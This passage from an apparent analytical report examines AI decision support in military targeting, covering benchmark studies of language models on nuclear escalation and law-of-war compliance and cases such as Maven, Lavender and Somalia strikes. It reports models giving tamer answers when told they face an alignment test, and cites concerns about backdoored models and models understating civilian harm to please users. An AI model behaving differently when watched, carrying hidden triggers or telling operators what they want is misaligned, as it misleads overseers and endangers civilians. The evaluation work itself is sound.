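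Jensen and colleagues measured how consistent newer models are. They gave 151 scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and asked every version of each question five times with the options in random order. In the escalation scenarios, the options ranged from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. The models gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of these prompts, with rates ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The nuclear options included threats, which the models chose much more often than nuclear use. Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers.

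The researchers used a setting that lets chance considerably influence the models' answers. A military system could use a setting that reduces this influence, which would make the answers more alike but not necessarily better. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

Inconsistency also lets an officer repeat a question until the model gives the answer the officer wants. If a model recommends a particular strike in 20 per cent of its answers, and the answers are independent, an officer who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). A record of only the last answer would not show the earlier attempts.

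Chupilkin tested how sensitive 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, were to wording. Each model rated its willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, given high or low values for the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military casualties, and cost. In half the runs, the prompt began with a sentence telling the model it was being tested for alignment with human values. That sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's rating fell.

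The sentence also changed which fact had the largest effect on the models' advice. Without it, that fact was the chance of success for 17 of the 20 models, while with it, that fact was civilian casualties for 12. The change came mainly from a fall in the weight on the chance of success, as the average weight on civilian casualties hardly changed. A buyer who announces a safety test may therefore measure behaviour that disappears in ordinary use.

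*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that the language of the prompt could affect whether a model chose a nuclear launch. The models advised a nuclear-armed country that was already winning against an opponent unable to retaliate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to launch in 40 per cent of 30 runs in English and in none of 30 runs in Japanese. Its launch rate rose to 93 per cent when Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to do all the analysis in English. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of the language.

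These launch rates are a poor guide to advice in a real crisis, because Touchent presented the decision as a board game, left civilians out of the prompt, and made launching a guaranteed win. The comparisons between nearly identical prompts are more useful. An instruction about the language of the analysis more than doubled the launch rate, which an officer would not expect.

Deadlines may also affect how models behave. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 nuclear crisis games. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenario. The result is a reason to include deadlines in tests of targeting advice, because requests about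 mobile launchers will nearly always have one.

A fires officer works within a war that has already begun, so a model's tendency to start one is little evidence of how well it would match a launcher to an enemy battery. Inconsistency and sensitivity to wording are more likely to carry over to fires problems, because they come from the way models generate text, but researchers would have to measure them on those problems.

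### Choosing targets within the law

*WARBENCH* is the public test that comes closest to targeting advice. In early 2026, Li and colleagues gave nine models 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and scored the models' plans. A plan could earn up to 3 points for choosing the right targets, 3 for allocating forces, 2 for timing and 2 for protecting its own side. The researchers converted the total to a scale from 0 to 1.

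With complete information, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 0.84. Its score fell to 0.74 when the researchers removed 40 per cent of the information, and to 0.48 when they instead replaced 40 per cent of the tactical details with conflicting reports from seemingly credible sources. Models tended to follow one report and ignore the contradiction. A fires officer could, for example, receive a confident plan based on a record showing 24 rockets, with no mention of a later message reporting six.

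The combined score does not show how often a model chose the right targets or the right forces. A plan with entirely wrong targets could still score 0.7 if everything else was perfect. The judges were also three of the nine models under test, so each helped to grade its own plans. They used checklists written by military law experts, and in a check on 27 scenarios their scores correlated strongly with those of human experts. This makes the scores more credible, but the judges may still have favoured their own plans.

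Li and colleagues also counted how often a plan complied with the law of war when a legal constraint applied. The best small model is far behind the large ones:

| Model | Compliance with legal constraints | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, the best of three small models | 38.5% | 0.7% |

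A unit that has lost its network connection may need a model small enough to run on a laptop. Developers often compress such models by storing their internal numbers less precisely. Compression to 4 bits reduced the compliance of another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent. A headquarters that tests a large model therefore learns little about the compressed one that its forward units may carry.

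Refusals were a poor indicator of legal judgement. All three large commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any of those set in post-Soviet Eurasia, which were comparably violent. Li and colleagues attribute most violations to the models' failure to detect that a legal constraint applied.

This may explain why models do much better on written questions about the law. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns and colleagues tested 21 models, most of them older or small, on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 had the best average, 95.4 per cent. One question asks what limits an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians. The wording makes clear that civilian harm is the issue, and the model only has to recognise the correct rule among three options. Even on this test, models did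 worse on questions that required them to weigh competing values.

GPT-4o did much worse when it had to apply the rules. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 crisis simulations in which one model played all six countries for 14 turns. GPT-4o ordered at least one strike on a civilian target in about a third of its 30 simulations, compared with about a sixth for Gemini-2.5 and about two-thirds for Llama-3.1. The available civilian targets included a hospital and a refugee camp.

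The share of simulations with at least one civilian strike can make such strikes sound more common than they were. If every country took its full three actions each turn, a simulation contained 252 actions. Llama-3.1, which chose civilian strikes most often of the three models, averaged 3.47 per simulation, or about 1.4 per cent of that total. Choosing at random from the 30 available actions, five of which were civilian strikes, would have produced 42 on average. The models clearly avoided civilian targets, but not reliably enough for military staff to stop checking their advice.

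Drinkall acknowledges that the menu may have encouraged aggression, since half the actions were strikes, and that the study had no human baseline. For strikes on civilian or dual-use targets, the average estimate of civilian deaths rose from 16.5 in the first four turns of the simulations to 27.7 in the last five. Single-question tests could miss such an increase, which would matter to a staff that uses the same model throughout a long operation.

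### Pairing units and supplying them

No public test appears to measure separately how well current models rank targets, choose firing units or advise on ammunition. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* comes closest to testing unit assignment. It used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to assign ten interceptors to ten incoming targets in one simulated scenario and update the assignments during the attack. The interceptors stopped every target, and the paper reports comparable results from conventional solvers.

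This result is weak evidence that a language model can replace a solver. The targets did not manoeuvre, and several methods may solve an easy problem perfectly. The design also allowed a conventional solver to supply the first assignment. The model was instructed to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better, so a model that copied the solver's list could have done just as well.

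Planning under supply limits seems to be harder. *IFPV* (2026) says that language models often produce infeasible actions when they plan in a single step. It proposes a system that accounts for weapon ranges and ammunition, divides the planning among several agents, and then tests the plan against a simulated opponent. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that language models would need to work with other tools for logistics, and that on their own they suit text analysis, answering questions and writing documents. This assessment is an opinion about suitable tasks rather than a measurement, and part of it came from the chatbot Copilot.

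A direct test would not be difficult to design. In the earlier example with two units and two targets, the best plan changes when target B's value falls below 5.6. Researchers could check whether a model's recommendation changes at that point and stays the same when they only reword the question. They could also repeat each question and include an outdated stock report to see whether the model points out the conflict. The solver's answer would give them a standard for comparison, which the crisis simulations lack.

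### Scope, data and human interaction

Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that commanders ask about an AI-DSS's scope, its data, and how people interact with it before they rely on it.

Scope means a clear definition of what the system should and should not do, with tests that cover those uses. Probasco and colleagues worry about products marketed as a general "battle buddy" that can identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, draft courses of action and send commands to vehicles. A developer may have tested such a product's summaries thoroughly but barely tested its plans, even though officers request both through the same interface. Scope also includes the setting. In *WARBENCH*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 in open or desert terrain and 0.80 in cities, so approval for one should not automatically cover the other.

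A commander should ask whether the training data supports the system's conclusions, how it was collected, how often it is updated and what irregularities it contains. Predictions of what an enemy commander will do lack the well-understood physics and relevant measurements used to predict where a ballistic missile will land, and more data cannot remove all the uncertainty.

None of the model tests above measured human interaction, meaning how the operator understands the output and what the person and the machine can do together. The experiments on cadets and students showed that people sometimes follow wrong advice, so a model's own score cannot predict the quality of the final decision.

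Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that policy on autonomous weapons has neglected decision support systems. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons, 3000.09, does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They attribute this neglect to the assumption that such software leaves human judgement intact because a person still authorises the strike. The assumption is mistaken because the software has already shaped the options by the time that person decides.

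Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that general-purpose models such as Claude can fail in ways that ordinary software does not. An enemy who tampered with a model could make it behave normally in tests and misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared. A model could learn to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm, or understate expected civilian harm because its users want to proceed. Researchers have observed these types of failure in experiments. Rosen and Anderson-Samways consider it plausible that they would affect military systems, but do not document a case in which one caused a wrongful strike.

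Some of the dangers they list, such as outdated data and overreliance, also affect rule-based software. A general-purpose model adds a further problem, because a staff may use the same model to summarise the intelligence, rank the targets and check the plan. Its mistakes could then recur at each step, much as reviewers miss a machine's errors when they rely on the same source it used.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also recommend keeping a readable record of the model's reasoning. This would help an investigator, but a written explanation can differ from the process that produced the answer. The staff should therefore also keep the exact prompt, the documents supplied, the model version and every answer the model generated.

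### The case for a restricted model

A defender of language models could reply that most of these tests gave the model more freedom than a staff needs to give it. A staff could instead use a model that only retrieves passages from approved documents, shows the source of each statement and leaves calculations to other software. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes MilChat, a military assistant that provides information on enemy equipment without an internet connection. Its job is much narrower than deciding what to attack.

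*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) describes a civilian system in which language models connect a user to a planning tool and a company's data. The user can ask why the tool produced a plan or what would happen if something changed. A military logistics officer could ask in the same way what would happen if tonight's convoy took a southern route. The planning software would do the calculation, and the language model would translate the question and the result.

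Some evidence suggests that restrictions help. When Li and colleagues had models judge whether plans were lawful, the models agreed with human experts in 88.9 per cent of cases using the experts' checklists and in 71.1 per cent using their own judgement. But the test covered only 27 scenarios, and the models graded plans rather than advising an officer. Specialised training may also help. In an example from *SALUTE* (2026), a set of test questions on defence, a model adapted to the field chose the right answer while two small general-purpose models chose a plausible wrong one. However, a specialised model that writes freely can still produce false statements.

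A model used for retrieval may accurately quote an outdated stock report, miss the later message that corrects it, or turn an officer's question into the wrong query for the planning tool. These errors are easier to find because a staff can compare each statement with its source and count the mistakes. High launch rates in a nuclear board game are not a good reason to reject a model for retrieval, but even if it retrieves documents with few errors, that does not justify letting it recommend strikes.

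## Records of use in war

Nobody can repeat a real strike with and without an AI decision support system (AI-DSS), whereas a staff in an exercise can work through similar problems both ways. Armed forces also rarely disclose which strikes involved AI. Even the force that carried out an attack may not know what an AI-DSS contributed to it, and Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that people without privileged access struggle to find out.

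On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. That month, Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that Project Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres from a parked car. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a condolence letter.

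Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties, and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the strike. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and says these assessments have not examined the technology behind the choice of target.

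The evidence from wars is mostly officials' statements about what the software can do, accounts from people who used it, and counts of strikes and deaths. Almost no public evidence links a particular recommendation to its result.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The US air and missile campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026 and lasted 38 days. Senior officials told reporters that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. According to Klare, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Maven generated the courses of action described earlier and identified the friendly unit best placed to strike a given target. After a strike, it could review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

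That description covers nearly everything a fires officer does. But Stanley was speaking at a Palantir conference, and the published accounts of his talk contain nothing on how often officers accepted the suggested unit or how often it was the right one. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, was similarly general, saying that AI tools sift data in seconds so that leaders can decide faster than the enemy can react.

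The scale of the strikes is better documented. The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) counts more than 13,000 targets struck, an average of about 340 a day. They include more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 targets in the defence industry. All the categories it lists add up to about 7,500, which leaves about 5,500 targets unidentified. It also gives no figure for targets struck by mistake, although news organisations reported the destruction of civilian facilities.

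General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that about 4,000 of the targets were dynamic, meaning that forces engaged them in real time (Shafaq News, *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran*, 2026). That is about 105 a day. Staffs could have examined many of the other 9,000 before the war began, so an average review time for the whole campaign, if the Pentagon ever published one, would be a poor measure of review time for the dynamic targets, which give an officer the least time to question a recommendation.

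Accounts of Claude's role differ. A Washington Post report carried by The News International cited three people familiar with Maven, who said that the system, which includes Claude, helped provide targets and priorities in real time. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. The Decoder, which also relayed the Post's reporting, wrote that the system had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Defense One objects to treating this as Claude's work, because the model is only one part of Maven. Detection models and conventional software could have supplied the coordinates and much of the ranking. The public accounts do not specify what each part contributed, so we cannot tell from the campaign whether language models choose targets well.

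Language models may have increased the number of targets Maven can process. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote the book *Project Maven*, says that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media (2026). Even the lower figure is about three times the average number of targets struck per day in Iran. Staff may examine several candidates for each target they strike, but the figures still suggest that something other than the software's capacity set the pace for most of the war, perhaps the supply of aircraft and munitions or the time people needed to approve strikes.

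Supply was a weak point by the Pentagon's account. The Decoder relays a Guardian report that Maven takes stockpiles into account when it recommends weapons. But in September 2026 Stanley said that the department was good at tactical uses of data but not at integrating its supply chains, and he asked whether they could sustain such a campaign for months or years. Both statements may be true, because software can have data on the national stock of a missile without having data on how many a particular ship has left.

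The war also sped up Maven's spread. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September. The US military already used Maven in every combatant command (its regional and functional headquarters). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) describes a March memo that makes Maven a programme of record, which gives it stable funding. Vincent (2026) reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that, from October, the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the commands it covers.

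These figures count people with access, many of whom may never handle a target. They show that the armed forces want the software, but they don't measure its accuracy. Stanley told an audience that troops had an "insatiable appetite" for it, Breaking Defense reported. The figures also imply that at least half of the users in September had less than nine months' experience with Maven. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a little AI background relied too much on wrong advice, so the newest users may need the closest supervision.

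### Gospel and Lavender

More is known about how Israel used AI in Gaza after October 2023, because intelligence officers spoke about it to the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call. They described two main systems, which commentators often treat as one.

Gospel searches intelligence for buildings and other structures that militants may be using, and recommends them to an analyst for review. Airwars notes that Israeli officers compared it to a "mass assassination factory" because it produced targets so quickly. The Israeli military has publicly acknowledged Gospel and said that the goal is a complete match between the system's recommendation and the analyst's own identification. A match gives little assurance if the system and the analyst rely on the same outdated record of who uses a building.

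Lavender recommends people as targets. According to the officers, it scored most of Gaza's inhabitants on how closely their behaviour resembled that of known members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Those above a cut-off became potential targets, who at one stage numbered 37,000. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days.

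Responsible Statecraft gives Lavender a "false positive rate" of 10 per cent and says that Israeli forces largely ignored it. The figure must be the share of flagged people who were not militants. In statistics, the term usually means the share of innocent people whom a system wrongly flags, but 10 per cent of Gaza's civilians would be far more than the 37,000 people on Lavender's list. If the rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly on it. The officers said the estimate came from a check of several hundred cases, and the error rate would have risen whenever commanders lowered the cut-off to lengthen the list.

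The Israeli military denied this account in 2024, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts differ more over how officers used the output than over what the computer contained. Officers could use a database that sorts people by their apparent links to Hamas as a target list, and only the records of individual approvals could show how often they did.

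Some who accept the officers' account argue that the limits set by commanders mattered more than the software. The officers said that in the first weeks of the war, commanders allowed a strike on a junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when a marked person had gone home, where family members were likely to be. The Israeli military rejected the claim that it set fixed allowances for civilian deaths and said it weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage for each strike.

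If the military launched 100 strikes on people Lavender had marked, 10 of whom were not militants, and each strike killed 15 bystanders, the most allowed, 1,510 civilians would die. If the software made no mistakes and the military launched only the other 90 strikes, 1,350 would die. If the error rate stayed at 10 per cent but the limit were five bystanders per strike, 510 would die. Real strikes would not all reach the limit, but as long as bystanders greatly outnumber the people targeted, the limit matters more than the error rate.

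However, the calculation fixes the number of strikes at 100, even though the software helps determine that number. A generous allowance for junior militants has a far larger effect when a program supplies 37,000 names than when analysts can name only a few dozen. Humans set the cut-off score and the allowance and decided to strike people at home, and the software made it possible to apply those choices to tens of thousands of people. Nadibaidze and colleagues likewise treat targeting doctrine and rules of engagement as a source of risk separate from faulty data and technical malfunctions.

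### Connecting observers to guns in Ukraine

Ukraine's best-known systems deal with the more familiar artillery problem of getting a target's location from the person who sees it to a gun that can hit it.

Kropyva, which began as a volunteer project, is a map application that runs on ordinary tablets. Artillery crews use it to see positions and calculate how to aim at a given point. GIS Arta assigns targets to units. A drone crew or forward observer enters a target, and the software compares the target's location with the positions and ranges of the available guns, mortars and rocket launchers, then passes the mission to a suitable unit. Press reports have likened it to a ride-hailing service. Delta covers a wider area, combining drone video, satellite images and reports from people on the ground on one map shared by headquarters and front-line units.

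Suppose a drone crew sees an enemy howitzer stop beside a wood. The shared map shows whether other sources have reported it and whether friendly troops are nearby. The pairing software finds two guns in range, one of which is already firing at another target, so it offers the mission to the other gun's crew. Their tablet calculates the aim, they fire, and the drone shows where the shell lands. Because the software connects the guns, they can stand far apart, which makes it harder for the enemy to destroy them together.

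Much of this is ordinary calculation. Nadibaidze and colleagues reserve the term "AI" for techniques that extract statistical patterns from large datasets, which excludes a program that compares distances. An officer can check a proposed pairing on a map. The likely errors are those in the earlier worked example, such as a gun that has moved, an outdated stock figure, or a friendly vehicle that an observer has marked as hostile. A shared system sends these errors to the gun as quickly as it sends correct reports.

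Press reports credit GIS Arta with cutting the time from sighting to firing from about 20 minutes to about one. That figure does not come from a published trial, but even a smaller gain would matter, because a faster strike is more accurate when the target soon moves. If a howitzer leaves its position ten minutes after firing, a unit that needs 20 minutes will shell an empty field or whatever has arrived there since.

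The U.S. military used Maven to help Ukraine. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, describes how the XVIII Airborne Corps passed "points of interest" to Ukraine from 2022. Each gave a time, an elevation and a slightly imprecise location for something the Ukrainians might want to strike. On some days the corps passed 70, and its record was 267 in one day, or about one every five and a half minutes.

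The label and the imprecision helped the United States avoid the appearance of fighting Russia directly. The imprecision may also have given Ukrainian units a reason to look again before firing. According to Airwars, Maven's performance was mixed, and snow, dense foliage and decoys are known to hinder it. The published figures count the targets passed on, but not how many were real or how many the Ukrainians struck or rejected.

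### Somalia before and after Maven

The most direct attempt to measure an effect on civilians concerns a much earlier version of Maven. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars, looks at Somalia, where US special forces received Maven's image-recognition models in December 2017. Airwars compared the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts, from which the deaths per strike follow:

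| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum estimate | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm, a modest claim that the figures support. The headline says that the introduction of AI "saw increased civilian harm", which suggests the stronger claim that Maven caused the increase. Airwars's partner, The Intercept, published its version as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). That title has the same implication, although the article names other causes and says that AI's role is almost impossible to establish.

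Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If strikes after December 2017 had killed as many civilians on average as earlier ones, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the additional strikes, and about 19 came from a higher average toll per strike.

The higher toll per strike could be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap at least that wide would appear roughly a quarter of the time. The figures are compatible with either a substantial rise or a small fall in the risk per strike.

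A larger problem is that nobody outside the military knows which of the 153 strikes used Maven, because that information is classified. Some almost certainly did not. Citing Manson's book, Kraus writes that the special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found it could sometimes help them spot people and vehicles, although more than half of its detections were wrong.

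If only a few strikes used Maven, the comparison could not have detected even a large increase or decrease in the risk of harm. For example, if Maven had assisted 30 of the 153 strikes and cut the risk in those from 20 to 10 per cent, while the risk in the others stayed at 20 per cent, the overall rate would have fallen only to 18 per cent.

The rules for strikes also changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". This loosened the earlier rules, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The Intercept (2019), citing research by Amnesty International, reported that attacks had at least tripled under Trump. The table shows more strikes and more harm per strike, which looser rules would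 produce with or without AI. The "before" period includes some months under the new rules. Comparing only those months with the period after December 2017 would partly account for the rule change, but would leave very few strikes in the earlier period.

The casualty records also have weaknesses. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. A change in who collects reports, or in how many journalists can reach an area, can change the count even if the number of deaths stays the same. The official figures are no better for comparison because they are too small to show a change in the rate. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had admitted to only two civilian casualties in Somalia in more than a decade, while internally tracking reports of at least 18 killed or wounded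 in the first half of 2019 alone.

The Somalia data therefore cannot show whether Maven made strikes safer or more dangerous. They do weaken the claim that Maven's early years prove AI spares civilians, because the best available figures contain no sign of it. They are limited evidence about the current system, which uses newer models and now ranks targets and suggests units, whereas the version in Somalia only marked objects in video.

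### Does faster targeting spare civilians?

Supporters of AI-DSS argue, with good evidence, that many civilians die because people misread what they see. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) examined thousands of incidents from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to find specific causes of civilian harm that AI might address. In one incident, a pilot linked information about a threat to the wrong place and attacked civilians and friendly forces there. Software that compared the threat's reported position with the aim point might have raised an alarm.

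In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians, seven of them children. Maven was not used in the strike. A member of the Maven team wrote that the victims would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone cameras sooner. That is possible if the model had detected the children. But Crootof attributes the mistake to confirmation bias, the tendency to read ambiguous facts as support for what one already believes. The operators saw a car and people but misjudged what they were doing, so a model that correctly labelled them "car" and "people" would not have corrected the mistake.

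During the 2019 raid in Syria on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to Shabibi, the men inside were farm workers on their way home. Two died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. If his account is correct, the software worked as designed, and its detection of the vehicle put the men in danger. In Somalia, the same ability had revealed a person hiding in the bushes during a raid, which may have protected American soldiers.

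Better detection gives an officer more things to attack and more information about each. Whether civilians benefit depends on how the officer uses the time the software saves. Some officers may use it to look for signs of a family in the building, and others to strike the next target. If a staff handles three times as many targets in the same hours, it can give each one only a third as much attention.

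Critics have some evidence that attention suffers. Kraus quotes an officer from Manson's book who responded to a rapid series of the algorithm's detections with "Accept. Accept. Accept." The detections may have been correct, as with any high acceptance rate. Manson told GZERO Media that the ability to cross-check is eroding as the process speeds up. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress at a September 2026 hearing that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. These are informed judgements, but none includes a measured error rate.

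The two sides disagree partly because they measure different things. Those who say that AI makes war more precise usually mean harm per strike, while those who say that speed multiplies errors usually mean total harm, so both can be right about the same campaign. If software prevented half of all misidentifications, and misidentification causes half of all incidents, harm per strike would fall by a quarter. Total harm would still rise if the number of strikes grew by more than a third. In Somalia the number of strikes grew by 139 per cent, so harm per strike would have had to fall by 58 per cent to keep total harm unchanged.

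A supporter can answer that more strikes in the first weeks may end a war sooner, and that a long war kills civilians too. This might have been true of the 38 days in Iran, but testing it would require estimating how long the war would have lasted with fewer strikes. The argument fails if the additional targets have little military value. A program that can always supply another target makes it easier to keep striking after the important ones are gone.

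Crootof would focus on the process around the software rather than the software itself. From 2022, the Pentagon set up offices to reduce civilian harm and hired about 166 people for the work. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, it eliminated the positions and closed the offices. Crootof's argument is persuasive, because those people could have used the same software to search for civilians. But comparing Iran with earlier campaigns would then be difficult for the same reason as in Somalia, since the Pentagon removed these safeguards while expanding Maven. A higher toll in Iran, including the children killed at a school in Minab, could reflect either change.

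The armed forces could gather the data that would separate these explanations. For every strike, they would need to record whether software detected the target, ranked it or proposed the unit and weapon, which version of the software they used, and whether anyone altered its recommendation. They would also need to record how long the review took, which rules of engagement were in force, and whether the target was planned or dynamic. Some of this information already exists. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that runs the Maven programme, said in 2025 that it had created a standard label for intelligence products generated by AI. If that label stayed with a target until the strike, Central Command could answer the question about al-Rawi.

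Data on outcomes has to come from a source other than the system's own damage reports, which tend to confirm that the weapon hit what the staff aimed at. Official reviews can provide such data. In a review of civilian harm required by Congress, the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Analysts should count harmful strikes as well as deaths, because two strikes like these can kill more civilians than hundreds of others combined, and a difference in deaths between two periods may be due to only a couple of events.

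With records like these, researchers could compare strikes made with and without the software, under the same rules and against similar targets. Commanders might still use the software mainly for the hardest cases, which would make it look worse than it is. Different units received Maven at different times, which partly solves this problem. If harm per strike changed in each unit soon after it received Maven, but not in units still waiting for it, a rule change that applied to every unit could not explain the pattern.

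To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 15 per cent in the share of strikes that harm civilians, researchers would need to compare about 900 strikes made with the software and 900 made without it. Somalia had 217 strikes in all. The war with Iran had more than enough, provided that many of them were made without Maven. If only 2 per cent of strikes harm civilians and the software reduces that to 1.5 per cent, researchers would need about 10,800 strikes in each group, and even the war with Iran did not have enough strikes for that.

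Strike records alone would also omit attacks that an officer called off because software warned that civilians were in the building, which is the benefit supporters care about most. To capture these cases, staff would have to log the targets they rejected, with the reason and the source of the warning. They could also use the log to count how many valid targets they rejected and how often a person found civilians that the software had missed.

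## What accident investigations found

Investigators of a single disaster can sometimes obtain evidence that strike counts leave out, such as recordings of the displays and testimony from the people who read them. The US Navy published an inquiry of this kind after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988. British and American reviewers published summaries after Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003. The Pentagon has published no report on the strike that destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, so what is publicly known comes mainly from journalists, independent researchers and anonymous officials.

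The ship and the Patriot batteries used older, rule-based software, and their crews thought they were defending themselves. But like a fires officer, the crews had to decide whether to trust a system's information about an object they could not see.

### USS Vincennes and the climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and military aircraft. About seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

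The Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, examined the recorded data and found that Aegis, the ship's combat system, had tracked the airliner correctly. Some later accounts still say that Aegis mistook it for a fighter. The airliner was climbing steadily in a civilian air corridor. Its transponder, which answers radar signals with an identifying code, was replying in Mode III, the mode that airliners use. Aegis did not determine the type of aircraft. The crew treated anything that took off from Bandar Abbas as "unknown, assumed enemy" until they had evidence otherwise.

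The F-14 identification came from an operator who reported a reply in Mode II, which only military aircraft use. The recordings contained no such reply from the airliner. Investigators thought the operator had probably aimed the identification equipment at the airport and left it there for about 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The equipment could then have picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

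After that report, crew members called out that the aircraft was descending, although it was still climbing when the captain fired. Fogarty attributed this to "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously make the data fit what they expect. The crew was already in a gun battle, and intelligence reports had placed F-14s at Bandar Abbas.

The displays made the mistake easier to make. The large screens showed where the aircraft was but not its altitude. An operator had to read the altitude from a small display and compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Fogarty recommended giving crews the option of showing altitude on the large screens.

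Later analysts proposed another explanation for the reports that the airliner was descending. Two ships had given it different track numbers. The network kept one and reused the other for an American aircraft that was descending far away, so anyone who entered the old number would have seen a falling altitude. If this happened, the operator read a correct altitude for the wrong aircraft, and the network's design was partly to blame.

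One crew member also looked for the flight in the airline timetable but missed it, perhaps because it had left 27 minutes late. Another warned that the aircraft might be commercial. The ship broadcast warnings and got no answer, but most went out on a military frequency that airliners do not monitor. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

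The Navy was investigating its own ship, and its public account did not disclose that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters. The altitude finding is more reliable because it comes from recorded data rather than the crew's recollections.

### Patriot and the missiles that were aircraft

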